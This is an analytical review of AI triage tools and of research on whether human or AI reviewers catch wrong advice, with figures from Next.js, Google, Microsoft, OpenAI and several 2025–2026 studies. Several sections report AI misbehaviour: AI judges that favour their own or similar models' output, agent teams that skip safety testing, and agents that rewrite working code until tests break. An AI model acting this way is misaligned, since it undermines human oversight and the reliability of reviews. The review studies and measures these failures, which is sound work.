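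The new agent reads the discussion, searches related code changes and, when necessary, tries to reproduce the bug on the reported version and on current ones. It then looks for evidence against its own conclusion and returns a summary, sources and a confidence score. Failing to reproduce the bug is not enough on its own for the agent to recommend closing an issue. In the first pass, the agent could not close anything. Maintainers read the evidence behind each result and decided whether to close the issue.

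Between 10 August and 4 September, the number of open issues fell from 2,244 to 995. The project closed 1,462 issues, including some that maintainers had handled separately. The agent classified 37% of them as already fixed, 19% as duplicates and 16% as expected behavior. Anyone who had filed or commented on an issue could have it reopened automatically within 14 days by giving a reason, but people did so for only three issues (0.2%).

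Hernanz reasonably takes this as a sign that most of the decisions were right, but the true error rate could be much higher than 0.2%. Many people who filed old reports may have stopped using Next.js or ignored the notification. If only one in ten people with a wrongly closed report asked to reopen it, three reopened issues would imply about 30 mistakes, or 2%. The count was also made before the 14 days had passed for anything closed after 21 August.

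The 0.2% describes decisions by the agent and the maintainers together. How often maintainers rejected the agent's recommendations would be a better measure, but Hernanz does not report this. The team has since started letting two agents close up to 25 issues a week without a maintainer when both agree and the first gives a confidence score of at least 80. The earlier result is little evidence of how well this will work. Vercel, the company behind Next.js, also uses the article to promote its agent framework and its service for running code.

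Leaving outdated issues open also causes problems. Streed's *AI-Assisted Triage Needs Receipts* describes sorting more than 900 open issues for the software project Prefect. Old reports can mislead the AI agents that contributors now use into working on bugs that no longer exist.

The makers of Zed, a code editor, track how their duplicate bot's suggestions turn out. Lena's *Add duplicate bot effectiveness tracking* introduced a script that records the outcomes on a project board. According to Zed's *Track duplicate bot effectiveness*, the script runs whenever someone closes a bug or crash report, and every two days for reports that are still open.

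| Outcome | What happened |
|---|---|
| Success | The bot suggested a duplicate and the reporter closed the issue |
| Assist | The bot suggested a duplicate and a staff member or other triager closed the issue as one |
| Noise | The bot suggested a duplicate, but someone else closed the issue for another reason, or it stayed open after triage |
| Missed opportunity | Someone closed the issue as a duplicate, but the bot had made no suggestion |

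These categories make it possible to estimate precision and recall:

Precision ≈ (Success + Assist) / (Success + Assist + Noise)

Recall ≈ (Success + Assist) / (Success + Assist + Missed opportunity)

Zed's script also marks some ambiguous results for a person to review. It does this when a triager closes an issue as a duplicate of one the bot didn't suggest, or when a reporter closes an issue without calling it a duplicate. The script records which version of the bot made each suggestion, so the team can see whether a new prompt or model helps.

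The estimates would still have some bias, because triagers see the bot's suggestion before deciding, and duplicates that both the bot and people miss are never counted. Zed has published the method but no known totals, so nobody outside the team can tell how accurate the bot is. The method is still better than counting closures, and any project with a similar bot could copy it.

### Faster responses at Anthropic and Google

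Other companies have mainly published figures on speed. Anthropic's *Claude on call* describes an agent that investigates failures in its continuous integration system, which builds and tests code changes automatically. One evening, about 44 tests for a new service were not running. Claude found that they had disappeared when someone turned on a feature flag (a switch for a new feature) that morning, and advised that it would be safe to turn the flag off. After a colleague did so, Claude confirmed within three minutes that the tests were back to normal.

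The median time from the opening of an incident to the agent's first analysis is 14 minutes, and the quickest analyses have named a root cause within four. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude's first analysis is sometimes wrong but does not report how often. A quick analysis can do harm if it is as wrong as the capacity diagnosis was. The agent also decides whether an alert can wait until morning, and there is no figure for how many serious alerts it left too long. It adds lessons from each incident to a file that it rereads in later investigations, so a wrong lesson could affect those as well. The article is marketing for Claude Tag, the Slack product that the agent runs on, and ends with setup instructions.

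Google has stronger evidence that AI advice saves time. *AI in SRE*, by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, describes several tools used by Google's site reliability engineers, who keep its services running. One tool suggests a likely cause for an incident and ways to check it. It reduced the average time to mitigation by 10% in an A/B test, which compared incidents with and without the tool.

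A second tool assembles a page of relevant evidence for each incident, and Google reports that it reduced the time by about 44%. That figure covers only the incidents the tool supports, and the paper does not explain how Google made the comparison. Neither result measures the accuracy of the advice, because a tool that wastes some time when it is wrong could still improve the average by saving a lot when it is right.

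Google's AI Operator also chooses mitigations. It can carry them out alone for minor incidents, but a person must approve them for critical operations. If it cannot find the cause, it is designed to hand the incident to an engineer with a record of its investigation. A separate system checks each proposed action before anything changes.

When Papapanagiotou and colleagues test this agent, they count a proposed mitigation as correct only if it exactly matches the details in the reference answer, such as which program to restore and to which version. A vague recommendation to "rollback" does not count. This scoring is much stricter than that of the Brave study, where a reply blaming "recent features" could pass.

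The best reference answers come from engineers, who accept, change or reject suggestions from Google's software. Busy engineers may accept a suggestion that is only roughly right, which would raise the agent's score if the agent made the same mistake. Google uses these answers to calculate the agent's precision and recall but has not published either figure, although the agent has run on thousands of incidents.

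The paper includes one example of AI triage applied to an AI failure. After AI Operator misdiagnosed an incident and failed to mitigate it, another model criticized its reasoning and filed a bug with a plan for improving the agent. Google does not report how many of these automated bug reports identify the real fault, or how often the proposed changes work.

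## Whether human and AI reviewers catch wrong advice

Many AI triage tools rely on a reviewer to catch their mistakes before anyone acts on them. The reviewer may be an engineer who approves a fix or, increasingly, a second model. Review helps only if the reviewer rejects wrong advice much more often than right advice. Researchers who study human reviewers have often asked the easier question of whether people find the advice useful, but a convincing wrong diagnosis can seem useful until someone acts on it.

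### Testers with AI log summaries

Ekström, Rhedin Stam and colleagues (2026), in *From Logs to Lessons*, watched eight testers at Volvo Cars look for the causes of real test failures in car software. Two testers worked separately on each of five failures. One had only the raw logs, and the other also had GPT-4o's summaries of them. Afterwards, the testers rated the work on the NASA Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire about how demanding a task is. The table gives median scores out of 100.

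| Measure | With summaries | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Overall load | 63.0 | 58.5 |
| Mental demand | 80 | 70 |
| Time pressure | 40 | 30 |
| Effort | 65 | 30 |
| Frustration | 20 | 30 |
| Own performance | 70 | 70 |

The summaries seem to have made the work more demanding but less frustrating, though there were only five sessions of each kind, so the differences could easily be chance. Most testers read the summary once at the start and then went back to the raw logs, and some had to be reminded that the summary existed.

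The testers were hopeful about the tool anyway. One reasoned that a bad summary does little harm, because the tester would have to search the logs in any case. That is true only if the tester notices the summary is bad. Another, with 13 years of fault-finding experience, said that the tool had presented normal behavior as a problem, and that someone who didn't recognize the behavior as normal might be misled.

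A summary can mislead in this way without containing a false statement. The testers explained that many errors in their logs are expected, because parts of the car are simulated or missing, and that developers often label harmless messages "fatal". In one published example, GPT-4o reported that a connection had failed because there was no route to the host, and advised checking the network settings. That advice would fit almost any failed connection. GPT-4o was not given the purpose of each test, so it could not determine whether the connection was supposed to work.

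Ekström and colleagues asked the testers whether they had ever felt misled, but a tester who believed a false statement would have no reason to say yes. The testers also drafted fault reports, which the researchers compared within each pair. The published results do not include how many drafts named the right fault, so the study is evidence about how people use summaries, not how well they detect errors in them.

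### Ratings from engineers who knew the cause

Microsoft researchers interviewed 25 engineers for *Recommending Root-Cause and Mitigation Steps for Cloud Incidents using Large Language Models*. They chose engineers who had each resolved a recent incident and could therefore recognize a wrong diagnosis, and asked them to rate the models' suggestions from 1 to 5. The table gives the average ratings. RoBERTa and CodeBERT are small, older models, and the other four belong to the GPT-3 family.

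| Model | Causes: correctness | Causes: readability | Mitigations: correctness | Mitigations: readability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 1.56 | 3.56 | 1.60 | 2.88 |
| CodeBERT | 1.72 | 3.68 | 1.52 | 3.04 |
| Curie | 2.40 | 3.08 | 2.28 | 2.52 |
| Codex | 2.40 | 3.52 | 2.28 | 2.80 |
| Davinci | 2.88 | 3.56 | 3.04 | 3.52 |
| Code-davinci-002 | 2.56 | 3.80 | 3.16 | 4.08 |

Every model scored higher for readability than for correctness, so readability was a poor sign of correctness. The gap was widest for the causes RoBERTa suggested. RoBERTa's advice was also extremely generic, with only four different mitigations for about 1,780 incidents. Its causes had scored higher than those of all four GPT models on ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap, but the engineers gave them the lowest correctness rating. Several engineers also complained about generic suggestions from RoBERTa and CodeBERT, so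 people caught generic advice that had scored well on word overlap.

But these engineers already knew what had caused each incident. They also picked the best of five suggestions from each GPT model before rating it, while RoBERTa and CodeBERT each produced only one. During an outage, an engineer would have to choose among the five without knowing the cause. One of the engineers interviewed worried that a wrong suggestion would lengthen an investigation, whereas the Volvo tester thought a bad summary does little harm.

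To settle that disagreement, researchers would have to give engineers a known mix of right and wrong diagnoses of failures the engineers had not yet solved, then count how many of each they accepted and measure the time they lost on the wrong ones. Neither the Volvo study nor the Microsoft study did this.

### AI critics that find and invent bugs

OpenAI ran an experiment closer to that design, though with code instead of diagnoses. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to point out errors in code that ChatGPT had written. Paid reviewers first inserted subtle bugs into the code, so the researchers knew of at least one real error in each piece. Other reviewers from the same pool then looked for errors. They typically had five years of Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each piece.

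CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught far more of the inserted bugs than the human reviewers did. When the errors were ChatGPT's own rather than inserted, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time. But both models reported more bugs that didn't exist and made more trivial complaints than the human reviewers did.

The number of real bugs a critic found and the number it invented tended to rise together, because a longer list of complaints is more likely to include both. McAleese and colleagues could adjust this balance. For each piece of code, they generated 28 critiques and kept the one with the highest score:

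score = predicted quality + *b* × number of passages criticized

A larger *b* favors longer critiques, which miss fewer bugs but contain more false alarms. The researchers did not know which setting would be best for the people using the critiques. For triage, the best setting would depend on whether a missed error does more harm than a wasted investigation.

In another test, paid reviewers edited CriticGPT's critiques, often by deleting comments. The edited critiques had fewer invented or trivial complaints than CriticGPT's own, but more than critiques written by people working alone. The reviewers evidently caught some of the model's bad comments but left others in.

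The researchers also had CriticGPT review ChatGPT answers that one reviewer had rated "flawless", most of which contained no code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a second reviewer read both the answer and the critique, and 24% of the time agreed that the problem was serious enough to lower the rating substantially. Without critiques, second reviewers rated "flawless" answers that poorly only 6% of the time. CriticGPT had probably found real errors that people had missed. But the 24% covers only answers it had flagged, and a confident critique may have persuaded some reviewers that a minor problem was serious.

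These critics are several generations old and read short pieces of code, whereas fixes for harness bugs often involve multiple files. The newer critic in the SelfHeal repair system added only a few successful repairs.

### Reviewers that make the same mistakes

A second model is most useful as a reviewer if it makes different mistakes from the first. If the first model blames a stronger or weaker model for the invented compression bug when the harness was at fault, a reviewer with the same tendency would probably approve the diagnosis. Researchers call such shared mistakes correlated errors.

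*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a question wrong. It used multiple-choice results from two public leaderboards.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

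Models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers. More accurate models did too, even when they came from different companies. In one case, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them. Choosing a reviewer from another company is therefore sensible but does not guarantee different errors.

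The figures for random choice assume that all wrong answers are equally tempting. A well-designed trick answer would attract many models, and many people, even if they had nothing in common. So some of the agreement may come from the questions rather than the models. The practical problem remains, because bug reports can also contain misleading clues.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure that allows for the models' accuracy. Two very accurate models will agree often simply because both are usually right. Their measure, CAPA, counts only the agreement beyond what independent models would show:

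CAPA = (*observed* − *expected*) / (1 − *expected*)

For questions with *k* possible answers, and models that give the right answer an average probability of *p*₁ and *p*₂:

*expected* = *p*₁*p*₂ + (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) / (*k* − 1)

The observed agreement is the probability that the two models would give the same answer if each chose at random according to its stated probabilities. Suppose two models are certain of every answer, and each is right on 80% of a set of four-option questions. If their errors were independent, they would both be right 64% of the time and choose the same wrong answer 1.3% of the time, so they would agree on 65.3% of the questions. If they agree on 80%, CAPA is (0.80 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or about 0.42. A score of 0 would mean that the models agree no more often than independent models would.

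Goel and colleagues had nine models mark the written answers of 39 models to difficult questions. The judges had no answer key and gave higher marks to models whose errors resembled their own, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and marks. Some of this correlation is justified, because accurate models deserve high marks and also tend to resemble accurate judges. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation was still 0.35 to 0.65, depending on the judge.

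For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On the multiple-choice version of the questions, the small Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%, so a team that relied on this judge would have chosen the worse model.

Kim and colleagues found a related problem when they used each judge's own answers as the answer key. The judges overrated models less accurate than themselves because they marked shared errors as correct. They underrated more accurate models because they marked right answers as wrong whenever their own answers were wrong. In triage, a weak reviewer could therefore approve a bad diagnosis or reject a good one from a stronger model.

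The problem may get worse as models improve. Goel and colleagues compared 130 models and found that more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. Both papers date from 2025, don't cover current models, and rely mainly on multiple-choice questions, where a judge can use only what it already knows. But a reviewer of a bug diagnosis can often open the log or rerun the failed task, and the result doesn't depend on what the two models have in common.

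### Preference for a model's own work

AI judges can also show self-preference, meaning they rate their own output too highly. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) describes a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, who found that more capable models were no less biased toward their own output, and sometimes more so.

The research organization Epoch AI tests models on its staff's regular tasks, including graphic design and planning research projects (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). In November, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six recent models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, and that the models preferred their own output to better human work. These results are a reason not to let a model approve its own diagnosis or choose between its own patch and a developer's, although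 the tasks did not involve triage.

Training a reviewer on expert judgments may help. Evans (2026) reports in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* that AI judges, including the best models, agreed only weakly with 6,749 scientists about the quality of research ideas. A 14-billion-parameter model trained on the scientists' ratings did up to 27% better than leading models. The best detector of faulty bug summaries was also a small, specially trained model, although it still missed most omissions.

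### How much review improves the advice

A reviewer's value depends on how good the advice was before review. Suppose a model proposes 100 fixes and 26 are right, about the same share as in the hand check of cloud mitigations. Suppose also that a reviewer accepts 90% of the right fixes and 30% of the wrong ones. These acceptance rates are illustrative.

- Right fixes accepted: 0.90 × 26 = 23.4
- Wrong fixes accepted: 0.30 × 74 = 22.2
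- Share of accepted fixes that are right: 23.4 / (23.4 + 22.2) = 51%

So about half the fixes accepted by even a fairly good reviewer would be wrong. If the reviewer shared many of the first model's errors and accepted 60% of the wrong fixes, 44.4 wrong ones would get through and only 35% of the accepted fixes would be right. The next table shows the results for other rates.

| Right fixes accepted | Wrong fixes accepted | Accepted fixes that are right |
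|---|---|---|
| 100% (no review) | 100% (no review) | 26% |
| 90% | 60% | 35% |
| 90% | 30% | 51% |
| 100% | 30% | 54% |
| 90% | 15% | 68% |

When most proposed fixes are wrong, rejecting more of the wrong ones helps much more than accepting more of the right ones. Accepting every right fix would raise the share of accepted fixes that are right from 51% to only 54%, while halving the acceptance rate for wrong fixes would raise it to 68%.

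Requiring approval from a second reviewer with the same rates would raise the share of accepted fixes that are right from 51% to 76% if the two reviewers' errors were independent. If the second reviewer always made the same decisions as the first, the share would not change. The Next.js project now lets two agents close issues when they agree, and the value of that rule depends on how often both are wrong about the same issue.

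### Agents that check less in teams

The calculation assumes that each reviewer checks the work. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, found that AI agents often check less when they work in a team. They compared single agents with teams of one project manager and eight coders, using five Claude models from Opus 4.1 to Mythos Preview. All agents in a team ran on the same model.

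In one task, the agents wrote a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient, but the researchers chose the costs so that no program could do both. The safety score was the share of sepsis cases the program caught.

Teams running on Mythos Preview scored about 59 percentage points lower than a single agent. The gap was about 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, building a program to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A model's results on its own, or in a team on a different task, therefore poorly predict how a team of its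 copies will behave.

The researchers attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Coders often kept to their own part of the program. Teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program on real data or to notice that it was missing sepsis cases. When they did notice, they were less likely to try to fix it.

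To test this explanation, Srinivasan and colleagues calculated how much each set-up improved on an ordinary team's safety score. They then checked how much of the improvement remained after accounting for whether any agent had tested the program, noticed the harm and tried to fix it.

| Set-up | Gain over an ordinary team | Share explained by the three behaviors |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24 points | 84% |
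| Team with a group chat | 13 points (not statistically significant) | 74% |
| Team with a safety lead | 26 points | 76% |
| Team with a safety document | 15 points | 6% |
| Team with both lead and document | 32 points | 62% |

The 84% figure is good evidence for the explanation, but it is probably somewhat too high. Claude Sonnet 4.6 knew each run's final result when it identified the three behaviors in the transcripts, which could bias its findings. It had to support each finding with a quotation, which limits this bias but may not remove it. On the news task, Opus 4.7 was the only model for which the same behaviors consistently explained part of the gap.

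Review did not reliably bring teams up to the level of a single agent, even when reviewers were told to test the safety of the whole system. The researchers tried separate reviewers, coders who reviewed each other, and a project manager who reviewed everything. No coder could finish a task until a reviewer had approved it. Telling every coder to take responsibility for the whole system also failed on the sepsis task.

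It worked better to make one coder the safety lead, who was responsible for ensuring that the finished program met the safety goal and could change any file to do so. In the most reliable set-up, teams had a safety lead and the project manager also wrote a document at the start setting out the safety requirements for the whole system. These teams did about as well as a single agent on the sepsis task. The same was true on the news task for every model except Opus 4.6, where a gap of 8 points remained. A similar arrangement with an independent ethics lead also worked when teams of Opus 4.1 agents wrote consulting proposals.

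These tasks measured how agents balanced safety against cost or popularity, not whether they could spot a wrong diagnosis. The document seems to have worked mainly by making the agents more cautious, which would not necessarily make a triage agent more accurate. The safety lead has a clearer use in triage. If one agent summarizes the compression bug, another diagnoses it and a third writes the patch, each may do its part well without anyone checking that the failure has stopped. A lead could rerun the twelve-file task and send the work back to any of them if the patched agent still started over.

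## How wrong or irrelevant fixes are reused

If a wrong fix gets past a reviewer, the team may save it in an incident database or in a file that its agents read, and a later model may then use it as if it were established. Engineers have good reason to reuse fixes, because many faults recur. The danger depends on what a system saves, what triggers the retrieval of a saved fix, and whether anyone checks that fix again.

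### Routes from one diagnosis to the next

| Route | What is stored | What triggers reuse | Where a check could stop a bad fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past incidents | The symptoms, cause and fix of each incident | A new report resembles an old one | Before the record enters the database, and before anyone applies the fix |
| Agent memory | Transcripts, or rules and summaries that a model wrote from them | The agent starts a similar task | When the agent saves or retrieves an entry, and after a poor result |
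| Instruction files | Commands, file locations and rules, in files such as CLAUDE.md | Every new session, whether or not the contents are relevant | During review of the file, and whenever the code changes |
| Postmortems and runbooks | An account of a cause, or steps for handling an incident | An engineer or agent looks up a similar incident | Before publication |
| Training data | No separate record, since the examples change the model itself | Any prompt | Before training, because a single example is hard to remove afterward |

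One route can also lead to another. A postmortem can become a source for the next diagnosis, so Palcuie wants engineers to review Claude's drafts before sharing them. *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* (2026) describes instruction files that a coding agent generated and nobody reviewed, which made the agent's first description of a project permanent.

### Wrong fixes and misapplied fixes

Some stored fixes never worked, and others worked for a different failure. In the invented report, compression removed the record of seven edits. If the team had saved "use a stronger model" as the fix, that advice would also have been wrong for the next user with the same bug. Rerunning the original task would have shown that the fix didn't work.

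Now suppose the team saved the right fix, which was to remove the line that deletes the edit records. A model might retrieve it for an agent that started over because of a crash, where it would not help. The saved record is accurate, so no check at the time of saving could have prevented this mistake. To catch it, someone has to compare the new failure with the old one before reusing the fix.

*Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) gives an example from a puzzle game. The action that brings two markers together on level 4 has the opposite effect on level 5, and the effect reverses again on level 6. All three runs by Claude Opus 5 carried the level 4 rule into level 5. One of them corrected the rule, then carried the corrected version into level 6, where it was wrong.

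### The chance that a copied fix works

In the earlier calculation, 51% of the fixes that a fairly good reviewer accepted were right, or 35% if the reviewer shared many of the first model's errors. Suppose the team stores every accepted fix, and 60% of the fixes that a model later retrieves apply to the new case. The chance that a copied fix is both right and relevant is then:

- With the fairly good reviewer: 0.51 × 0.60 = 31%
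- With correlated errors: 0.35 × 0.60 = 21%

This assumes that the model copies one retrieved fix without checking it, and that wrong fixes are no more likely than right ones to be retrieved for unrelated failures. The second assumption may be too optimistic, because Tran and colleagues found that models often give vague or invented causes, and a vague record resembles many later reports.

The 60% figure is only an illustration. In *A Self-Defining Operator for Distributed Applications*, Li, Anderson and colleagues (2026) found that 8%, 48% or 53% of retrieved repair guides applied to a new cloud incident, depending on the retrieval method. In some fields, past cases may hardly help. *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (2026) reports that failures in self-driving trucks are too varied and rare to solve by retrieving old tickets.

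The next table changes one or two assumptions at a time.

| Change | Right and relevant | With correlated errors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 21% |
| Only 48% of retrieved fixes apply | 25% | 17% |
| The model checks each retrieved fix, keeping 90% of those that apply and 30% of those that don't | 42% | 28% |
| A test that reproduces the bug replaces the reviewer | 45% | Not applicable |
| Both the test and the check before reuse | 62% | Not applicable |

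The rows with a test use a pass rate for wrong fixes taken from the repairs to harness bugs, where 21 of mini-SWE-agent's 182 unsuccessful attempts (11.5%) still passed the test. These rows also rest on the assumption that every right fix passes. Checking at both points helps most, because the test removes wrong fixes and the later check removes irrelevant ones.

If the model stores each copied fix as the answer to the new case and nobody checks it, the chance that the next copy works falls from 31% to about 18%.

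### Evidence that agents copy stored outputs

*How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested how closely agents follow their own past work. One agent wrote code to answer questions about hospital records, another planned a car's path, and a third identified attacks on a network. Most of the tests used GPT-4o-mini, now an old model. Each agent started with 100 or 180 saved examples and worked through at least 1,200 tasks under one of four rules about what to save.

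| What the agent saved | Hospital records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Every result | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Results that a model approved | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Results that matched the known answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

The agent did worse when it saved every task and output than when it saved none, though only slightly worse on the network task. When a new task closely resembled a stored one, the agent's output usually resembled the stored output too, whether or not the stored output was right.

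To measure how errors spread, the researchers repeated the driving test with the same retrieved examples but replaced the agent's stored answers with correct ones. The agent did better with the correct answers from the start. When it had saved every result, or every result a model approved, the gap grew during the run, which is good evidence that the stored errors were causing some of the new ones. When it had saved only results close to the known answer, the gap shrank and eventually disappeared.

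None of these tasks involved diagnosing bugs. The best rule also relied on known answers, which stood in for a careful human check. A triage team doesn't have those answers, so its results would probably fall between the last two rows.

### Memory in diagnosis and repair

Li and colleagues tested how memory affects incident diagnosis. They planted faults in four cloud applications and had Claude Sonnet 4.6, running in Claude Code, diagnose the same sequence of 200 incidents with each of four kinds of memory.

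| Memory | Correct diagnosis | Correct diagnosis and repair |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.3% | 62.7% |
| The five most similar past incidents | 65.3% | 59.4% |
| Past incidents that the model chose from summaries | 43.4% | 31.8% |
| Playbooks with detectors | 75.3% | 65.4% |

The model did worst when it chose the past incidents itself. Once an old incident looked relevant, the model tended to pursue the explanation from that incident even when later evidence supported a different one. It also spent a lot of time reading old transcripts.

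The last row is the researchers' own system. After resolving an incident, the agent writes a playbook for recognizing and repairing the fault. It also writes a detector, a small program that checks the running application for signs of the fault and brings up the playbook if it finds them. The system led the agent without memory by about five incidents in 200, which could be chance. The clearer benefit was speed. In a separate test on 30 variations of known faults, the median time to a resolution fell from 584 seconds without playbooks to 282 with them, but the agent solved 18 incidents with playbooks and 19 without.

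The agent saves a playbook once its health checks pass. Those checks show only that the symptoms have stopped, so some playbooks may contain a wrong diagnosis. Li and colleagues scored whether the retrieved playbooks were relevant, but did not count how many were wrong.

In *MemDev-Bench* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), DeepSeek-V4-Flash worked on a series of tasks in an ordinary Python project while a memory system saved what the model learned. The model then tried a new task in the same project. The table shows averages across five memory systems. "Newly solved" and "newly failed" are relative to the model's results without memory.

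| Tasks | Result | No memory | Related history | Unrelated tasks added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 133 hard tasks | Solved | 35.3% | 39.9% | 38.8% |
| | Newly solved | | 11.7% | 11.5% |
| | Newly failed | | 7.1% | 8.0% |
| 50 easy tasks | Solved | 94.0% | 94.9% | 93.5% |
| | Newly solved | | 3.4% | 3.2% |
| | Newly failed | | 2.5% | 3.7% |

Memory helped overall on the hard tasks, but new failures canceled more than half of the gain. On easy tasks with a mixed history, it did slightly more harm than good. These differences are small, and results varied between runs.

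The researchers therefore read the failed transcripts for tasks that the model had always solved without memory. In 115 of them, memory had visibly influenced the mistake. The most common mistake was applying a past solution to the wrong component or stage, often after finding the right file. The model also reused solutions whose assumptions did not fit the new task, most often when the history contained only related tasks, so a record from the same part of the project can still be misleading. These categories do not show whether the stored solution had worked the first time.

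The effect may also depend on the model. *REM* (2026) compared five models and found that memory helped some coding agents but made the strongest ones worse, although it ran most comparisons only once.

### Errors that return after deletion

Deleting a wrong rule may not get rid of the error. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, describe how it could come back:

1. An agent draws a wrong rule from a past task and saves it.
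2. It follows the rule in a later task, and the transcript records what it did.
3. Someone deletes the rule but keeps the transcript.
4. The agent looks for lessons in the transcript and writes much the same rule again.

The experiments used household, shopping and science tasks, not bug diagnosis. In one, Qwen3-Coder-Next attempted 30 tasks in simulated phone and computer apps. It completed 23% of them without saved rules, 40% with useful rules and 20% with wrong ones. It completed only about one fewer task with wrong rules than with none, which is weak evidence of harm. The larger difference between useful and wrong rules is fairly good evidence that the content of the rules matters.

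The evidence for step 4 is weaker. The researchers called a rule suspect if the agent did worse on tasks where it retrieved that rule. In most of the six settings they examined, rules written from transcripts in which the agent had used a suspect rule were more often suspect themselves. But hard tasks could produce this pattern even if no error passed from one rule to another, and the results do not include the number of rules in each group.

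No known study has followed a wrong diagnosis of an agent bug through review and storage to the next diagnosis. The experiments above each cover part of this process, but on other kinds of tasks.

Research on model collapse is a looser comparison. Wang and colleagues cite studies in which repeated training on a model's own output made later models less faithful to the original data. Most triage systems do not retrain the model after each incident, and they keep receiving new logs and user reports from outside. The comparison would be closer if a company regularly trained its triage model on that model's own unchecked diagnoses.

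### Outdated instruction files

Coding agents give instruction files a lot of weight, even when the existing code contradicts them. In *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, Xu and Wu (2026) built 40 small projects in which the instruction file specified one coding convention and the existing code used another. Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5 and Codex with GPT-6 Sol then added a feature to each project. The agents followed the file in 90.1% of their choices.

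Claude Code pointed out the conflict between the file and the existing code in 79 of its 80 runs but still mostly followed the file. Codex rewrote existing code to match the file in 20 of 80 runs, and the project's original tests failed in 17 of those. An agent cannot always tell whether the file is outdated or the code breaks a rule the team still wants, so following the file can be reasonable, but rewriting working code in a way that breaks its tests is hard to defend.

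Xu and Wu attribute this to the harness presenting CLAUDE.md as an instruction and the code as tool output. Developers train models to give tool output less authority, partly to protect them from malicious text hidden in files and web pages. If they are right, a wrong lesson may do more damage in CLAUDE.md than in a database of past incidents.

*When Instruction Files Go Stale* (Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues, 2026) studied three real outdated instructions in 732 runs. One was a test command for the project pyflow, whose tests had moved to another folder. Agents used the old command in 78 of 80 runs. In 19 of Sonnet 5.5's 40 runs, its first check of the repair ran no tests, often while the shell reported success. The agents nearly always recovered and fixed the bug, but none of them corrected the instruction file, so the next agent would face the same problem.

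### When reuse helps

The case for reuse is strongest when people have already confirmed the stored outcome. *Leveraging Resolved Incident History for LLM-Assisted Software Bug Diagnosis* (Guan, Xu and Rogers, 2026) used 1,172 resolved bugs from Dataverse, a system for storing research data. GPT-4o-mini turned the developers' discussions into short records of each bug's symptom, cause and fix. GPT-5.2 then diagnosed each bug using the three most similar records from other bugs.

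With records, the average score for diagnosis rose from 0.238 to 0.931 out of 1, and the score for proposed fixes rose from 0.184 to 0.809. Unstructured excerpts from past issues raised the diagnosis score to only 0.325, so the format mattered as well as the source.

These gains are probably larger than a team would see on new bugs. The researchers describe no date cut-off, so a diagnosis could draw on a later report of the same problem. The retrieved records were also very close matches, averaging 0.88 out of 1 for similarity, so many bugs may have had near-duplicates in the collection. Another model did most of the grading, but people checked its decisions on 123 issues and found them reasonable.

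Other results favor reuse. *SWE-Exp* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2025) saved lessons from both successful and failed repairs and solved 73.0% of SWE-bench Verified with Claude 4 Sonnet. The written guidance for harness bugs also seemed to help on unseen projects, though its baseline was inconsistent. Adding similar past incidents in CloudIR-Bench mostly raised word-based scores, which are weak evidence that the advice was right.

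*Learning from Repair Experience* (2026) found that an agent's repairs to security bugs improved as it retrieved more past cases, then got slightly worse as it retrieved even more.

### Safeguards that researchers have tested

| Safeguard | Result | Error it mainly addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Save only results that match a known answer | Success rose by 3 to 26 percentage points compared with saving everything | Wrong fixes |
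| Have a model approve each new rule | Success on shopping tasks rose from 38.7% to 46.0% | Wrong fixes |
| Delete entries that repeatedly led to poor results | Gains of 1 to 4 points when known answers defined a poor result; changes of −8 to +1 when a model judged | Both |
| Discard rules after each task but keep the transcripts | Gains of 3 to 28 points in four comparisons | Both |
| Check the running system before using a playbook | The agent rejected irrelevant playbooks in 9 of 30 new incidents, with no loss of accuracy | Irrelevant fixes |
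| Tell agents that existing code outranks documentation | Choices that followed the code rose from 4.2% to 91.4% | Outdated instructions |

The first and third rows come from Xiong and colleagues, the second and fourth from Wang and colleagues, the fifth from Li and colleagues and the last from Xu and Wu. The tasks differ too much to rank the safeguards by the size of their effect.

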